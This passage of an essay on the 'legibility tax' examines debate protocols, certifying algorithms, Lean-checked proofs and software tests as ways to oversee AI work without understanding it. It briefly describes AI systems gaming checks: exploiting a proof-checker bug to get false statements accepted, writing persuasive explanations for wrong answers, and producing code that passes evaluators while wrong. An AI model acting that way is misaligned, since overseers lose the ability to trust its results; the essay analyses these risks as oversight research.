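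For a debate with d levels of recursion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

- Completeness: an honest prover with a ρ-stable argument, all of whose claims it can answer, earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does.
- Soundness: for any prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that keeps the prover's average reward to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small margin.

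Together, the results mean that a prover can't do well on average by giving wrong answers if the estimator plays well enough. This soundness guarantee holds even when the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated. A July 2026 version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability.

The result is theoretical and rests on demanding assumptions. People must judge the final small questions correctly, and training must bring both models close to the strategies the theory describes. The guarantee covers average rewards, so the judge may still be wrong in a particular debate. "Comparable computing power" is a generous description, because the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each level. For ten claims, that factor is about a billion, so each argument would have to be split into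 only a few claims at a time.

Fragile arguments also increase the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal. That number grows roughly as ρ^d. With five levels, it is about 1,000 for a ρ of 4 and 100,000 for a ρ of 10.

If a model has the right answer but only unstable arguments for it, the method rejects those arguments because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. A company that used the method would lose those answers. This loss is a true legibility tax, and the company would see it in its measurements.

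### A right answer without the reason

In the software debate, the judge learned which version of a library the company was running but not how the code worked. The engineer with the two alloys learned that they were different but not why. Checks like these help people spot errors without helping them follow the work, so an easy check can meet a requirement for correctness without meeting one for understanding.

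Suppose the turbine manufacturer tries the new blade in a test engine and finds that it lets the turbine run 80 degrees hotter. If the company requires only that its engineers confirm this gain, the tax is zero, and the system's explanation can't have biased the measurement. But the engineers may also need to know why the blade stays cool, so that they can repair it or predict how dirtier fuel would affect its channels. They can't learn that from the test. If the company requires that understanding too, the tax could still be 50 degrees, as in the original example.

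The reply therefore defeats the argument when three conditions hold. Errors must be local enough to reduce to facts a person can check, the check must be sound even against outputs selected to pass it, and correctness must be the only requirement. Premise 4 then fails, because a working check exists. The factors of a large number meet all three conditions, as do many outputs that come with a machine-checked proof. Ordinary software tests often fail the second, as they did in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

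Design rationale doesn't meet the conditions because the company wants to know why the engineers should prefer one design, which a successful test of that design doesn't show. Long-term effects may have a definite right answer, but it can arrive too late. A blade that runs well for 100 hours in a test engine may crack after 20,000, and the company has to decide before then whether to sell it. A critic could point to a suspicious joint, but the engineers would still need either a reliable model of how the metal ages or years of waiting.

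Research judgement is harder still to check. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* observes that some parts of AI safety research are easier to evaluate than others. Reviewers can rerun an experiment to check the reported result, but they can't learn from a rerun whether the experiment was worth doing or whether a whole line of research rests on a mistaken idea. Two AI systems could debate such a question for many rounds without reducing it to a fact that someone could look up.

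## Proofs and certificates that need no explanation

A debate ends with a person judging a small question, and that person can still be wrong. For an independently checkable artifact, a simple program does the judging without using an explanation, so the reviewers' error b is zero for whatever the program tests. People may also want to know things the program doesn't test.

### Answers that come with a certificate

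*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) describes programs that return a certificate with every answer, which is an easily verified proof that no bug has made that particular answer wrong. The user checks the certificate by hand or with a second program, and doesn't have to trust the program that gave the answer.

Suppose the turbine manufacturer fits wireless sensors to a test engine. Some pairs interfere if they transmit on the same frequency, and only two frequencies are available. We can draw each sensor as a point and join every interfering pair with a line. The company needs to know whether it can colour the points red and blue, one colour for each frequency, so that every line joins two different colours. An ordinary program outputs yes or no. The certifying version in Mehlhorn's lecture, also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, returns a colouring if the answer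 is yes. If the answer is no, it returns an odd cycle, which is a closed loop with an odd number of lines.

*Graph colouring algorithms* (2015) gives a method for any network that is all in one piece:

1. Colour one point red.
2. Colour its neighbours blue, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on, recording which point led to each new one.
3. If every line joins different colours, return the colouring.
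4. If a line joins two points of the same colour, trace back from both ends until the two trails meet, and return the loop made by the trails and the line.

For example, five sensors, A to E, might form a ring in which each interferes with its two neighbours. A is red, B and E are blue, and C and D are both red, so the line from C to D breaks the rule. The trails C–B–A and D–E–A meet at A, and the line from C to D closes them into a loop of five lines. A loop found this way always has an odd number of lines. Colours alternate along each trail, and both trails start from the same colour and end at the same sensor, so their lengths are both odd or both even. Together they therefore have an even number of lines, and the line between their starting points makes the total odd.

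The user checks a colouring by looking at each line once, and checks an odd cycle by confirming that its lines are in the network and counting them. An odd cycle rules out a colouring because colours would have to alternate around the loop, and with an odd number of points the last would match the first. An answer that passes its check is right even if the program that found it is full of errors. Mehlhorn notes that a simple change to the standard algorithm is enough to produce the certificates, so requiring them adds almost no work here, and that estimate doesn't depend on human ratings.

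Mehlhorn uses matching problems to show how little a user needs to understand. Suppose a program pairs engineers with tasks, one to one, and reports that at most nine pairs are possible. Its certificate is a list of nine engineers or tasks such that every permissible pair includes at least one of them. No engineer or task appears in two pairs, so each pair must include a different entry from the list, and a tenth pair is impossible. The user has to follow that short argument but doesn't need to know why such a list always exists, which is a separate theorem.

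Some answers have no known certificate of this kind. *GraphTrials* (2024) gives the example of a loop that visits every point of a network exactly once. If such a loop exists, the loop itself is the certificate, but if none exists, nobody knows a certificate that is always easy to check. A company that accepted only certified answers would therefore lose many correct "no" answers, which is a legibility tax. In another lecture, Mehlhorn counted more than 50 certifying algorithms but left open whether every problem has one.

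The checking program can also contain a bug. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) deals with this by proving mathematically that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the answer is right. A computer can check that proof too.

### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is software for writing proofs in a formal language and checking every step. A formal proof includes the steps that proofs for human readers skip because they seem obvious, down to the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

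In Lean, a proof is an object that the software can inspect. A proof that A implies B is a procedure for turning any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step is valid, down to the axioms. It accepts only complete proofs, whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote them, and even if thousands of attempts failed first.

In a typical case, *A Machine-Checked Proof that Gardam's Ã₂ Lattice Does Not Have Unique Products* (2026) used an unverified search program to find the necessary data, which Lean then checked independently. A bug in the search could have wasted time but couldn't have made the theorem false.

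The kernel is also software, and in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug that would have let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one. Running a second, independently written checker makes such an exploit harder, though not impossible. An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs could learn to exploit bugs like this, much as one rewarded for human approval could learn to write persuasive explanations for wrong answers.

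### What people still have to read

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes a statement. People have to check whether the statement is the one they wanted.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard writes a version in Lean that covers all natural numbers a, b and c. It looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Its negation has a very short proof using three zeros, so a careless author could end up with a valid, computer-checked proof that "Fermat's Last Theorem" is false.

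A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is harder to notice. Suppose the turbine manufacturer wants a proof that every blade in a certain class will survive 20,000 hours, but the definition of the class accidentally requires walls both thinner and thicker than 2 millimetres. No blade can meet that definition, so the statement is true only because the class is empty, and Lean will accept a proof of a few lines. If the engineers read only the AI system's summary of the statement, a persuasive summary can mislead them just as a persuasive explanation of the blade could. Their b then depends on how well they check the statement, even though the proof is valid.

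A paper can come with Lean code even though Lean hasn't checked its main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that of 290 theorems with such code, about 38, or roughly one in eight, had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from later in the paper.

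Authors can prevent this by listing what the code covers. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table matching its theorems to the Lean code. The code includes the main theorem as stated, but Lean hasn't checked some other results, including a probability estimate and several consequences. In the work on Gardam's lattice, the theorem matters for a conjecture of Kaplansky's only if the lattice has a further property, which the paper takes from Gardam's earlier work and Lean also didn't check.

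### Two very large proofs

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap. Wiles took a year to repair it, working partly with Richard Taylor. The published proof was 129 pages long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. They produced 13 million lines of code and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

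People contributed very little to the proof directly. The technical companion, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, reports that they sometimes suggested priorities but wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. The agents checked one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones. Two independent checkers examined the finished proof, and one of them confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts maintain. A sceptic therefore needs to read only the one-line statement, which is about whole numbers, and can rely on the checkers for the other 13 million lines.

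The second proof is about groups, which describe symmetry. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group, because doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the 24, and each can be undone. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, a little like prime numbers among whole numbers. The classification theorem lists them all: 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

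Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which put the proof into Lean in 24 days and 43.1 million lines. This exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were serious enough for Axiom to list as noteworthy deviations.

The most substantial flaw affected the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that the classification needs. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on an assertion that has counterexamples. Both the theorem and the classification are still true. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, identifies one counterexample as the group PSL₂(49). It adds that Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on the repair, which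 needed a new theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, describe the result as an alternative route around the published flaw.

So a false step stayed in the literature for 40 years, in a field whose specialists read proofs professionally. A person wrote the proof, so training on human approval can't explain why readers missed the error. People can accept a long argument because each part looks sound, and a comparison between AI work and human work shouldn't assume that readers fully check the human work.

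The statement of the classification takes much more reading than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, because it has to define every group on the list. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library, and hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom could prove the theorem. If someone had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real one would usually be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This argument is good but incomplete. If a definition let in an extra group, every finite simple group would still be on the list, and the theorem would still be true.

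Independent definitions could help catch mistakes. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups separately and proves their sizes and simplicity. If someone proved that these groups match Axiom's, a mistake would survive only if it occurred in both places.

### What the checkable form cost

Requiring a checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem caused no loss of performance, because the theorem is the same with or without Lean. But meeting the requirement took 11 days and about six billion output tokens from a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Checking the proof also takes a powerful computer. Buzzard's own ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

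That effort used to be far greater. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. The closest comparison on a single theorem is the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that 15 people took six years to formalize it, while a Chinese-led team with an AI workflow formalized it and three other theorems in about seven months. Individuals can now take on smaller projects. Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize a theorem about sums of three primes in three days.

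All these theorems already had human proofs, so the figures cover translation and repair but not discovery. New results are a better guide to the tax. OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down came with a Lean version, which Quanta Magazine reports gave mathematicians confidence in the proof. The tax may sometimes be negative, because Anthropic finds that writing Lean seems to help Claude prove new results by letting it test its ideas against partial proofs as it goes.

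These theorems are famous, and companies were willing to spend a great deal on them, so they may not be typical. OpenAI's October release is a rough guide to more ordinary output. About 45% of its papers came with Lean code. If around one in eight of those lacked the main theorem in Lean, a rule allowing only computer-checked main results would have let through about 40% of the papers on the day of release, a tax of about 60% of the output.

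That figure overstates the lasting loss. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were finished. If so, much of the tax would have been a delay, which Leike counts separately from lost performance. The rule would also have held back three papers that had no Lean code and that OpenAI has since retracted because of a sign error. None of these numbers required anyone to judge whether an explanation was convincing, so approval training could have biased them only by leading people to misread the statements.

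### Whether anyone understood more

A person who read one line of Axiom's code every second for eight hours a day would need more than four years to finish it. Few people will read either proof, and nobody needs to read one to trust it. Buzzard, who holds a grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, told The Next Web in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. This is expected, because the agents followed a route that specialists already knew. The code is mostly machine-written and not yet acceptable to Mathlib. Anthropic itself thinks a formal proof shouldn't replace an exposition that people can follow.

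Specialists learned from Axiom's project that a step they had relied on was false, and they got a new theorem and a list of errata. But they learned this by working on the failure and writing a paper about the repair. Lean's acceptance of the finished proof showed only that nothing else was wrong.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but object to treating solutions as the goal, because solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to require new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified over many years until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that producing true statements ever faster will overwhelm this process.

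In their declaration, the medallists don't dispute that the proofs are correct. Their complaint has the same form as the argument about the legibility tax, with solved problems in place of approval. A solved problem used to be good evidence that somebody understood more, but it no longer is once a system can solve problems without passing the understanding on. The textbook is also a fairly demanding test of demonstrated understanding, since students have to apply the ideas to exercises they haven't seen. But the medallists give no measurements, so their declaration is expert testimony about a risk and doesn't show how much understanding mathematics is losing.

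Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematical understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups was already more than any one person could absorb, and interpreting an AI system's work may also take a group of mathematicians. This is a fair point about the standard of comparison, since a company that required one engineer to understand every part of a turbine would reject even turbines designed by people. But the group would still need time and people willing to do the work, and the medallists worry that it will have neither.

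Researchers could settle part of this by giving mathematicians a new theorem with its formal proof, with a written exposition, or with both, then asking them to prove a variant or say where the argument fails if one condition is dropped. The difference in scores would show how much the exposition taught them. Lean could check many of the answers.

### Software and machines

Outside mathematics, the most common check is a test. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* gives an example of how much testing can miss. A program in a widely used library of algorithms, which decided whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines, had an error that went unnoticed through years of intensive use. A certifying version returns either a plan for such a drawing or a part of the network that makes one impossible, so a user who checked these certificates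 would have caught the first wrong answer.

Tests do justify a limited claim about how often a program fails. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, the chance that it passes 300 random tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A program that passes all 300 therefore probably fails on less than 1% of inputs of that kind. This calculation assumes that nobody chose the program for passing those tests, so it doesn't apply to programs like the ones that satisfied Wen and colleagues' evaluators while being wrong. It also doesn't rule out a flaw that only one rare input triggers.

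A formal specification goes further, because it allows a proof that a program behaves as specified on every input. Engineers have used proof assistants this way on cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, as Galois notes in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, although even experts found the work slow and prone to error. A formal specification can still fail to capture what its writer intended. Suppose a company specifies that a sorting program must return its results in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. The company also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and to specify speed or privacy if it cares about them.

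With machines, the specification describes a model of the world. The turbine company could prove that its control software cuts the fuel whenever the sensor reads above 1,500 degrees, but the proof wouldn't cover a sensor that has melted and reads 900. A proof about the blade would show that it stays cool if the metal follows certain equations, and only experiments can show that it does.

Replicated experiments are the closest thing to a certificate for such claims. If three laboratories each run the blade and measure a gain of 80 degrees, a faulty thermometer or an invented result is unlikely to explain the agreement. But if they all used the same clean fuel, the gain might not hold for other fuels.

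| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tests | A low failure rate on similar inputs | Rare failures and flaws selected to pass |
| A certificate with each answer | That this answer is right | How the program found it |
| A formal proof about a program | Correct behaviour on every input, as specified | Whether the specification and the model of the world are right |
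| A replicated experiment | That the result recurs under the same conditions | Its cause, and what happens under other conditions |

Some claims have no certificate because nobody can write them down completely. The company may want to know whether a specification covers everything its customers care about, or whether a design will be easy to adapt to an engine that doesn't exist yet. It has to rely on its engineers' judgement for these claims, so the quality of the AI system's explanation matters again.

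Suppose the company gets two versions of the control software, one with a proof and one without, and both run the turbine equally well. If its engineers have read the specification carefully, the company can believe that requiring a proof didn't reduce performance, however the AI system was trained. It still wouldn't know how much performance it would lose by requiring software that the engineers understand well enough to modify themselves. The comparison doesn't measure C, the performance of the best work that people understand, because the software could pass the proof check without anyone understanding it.
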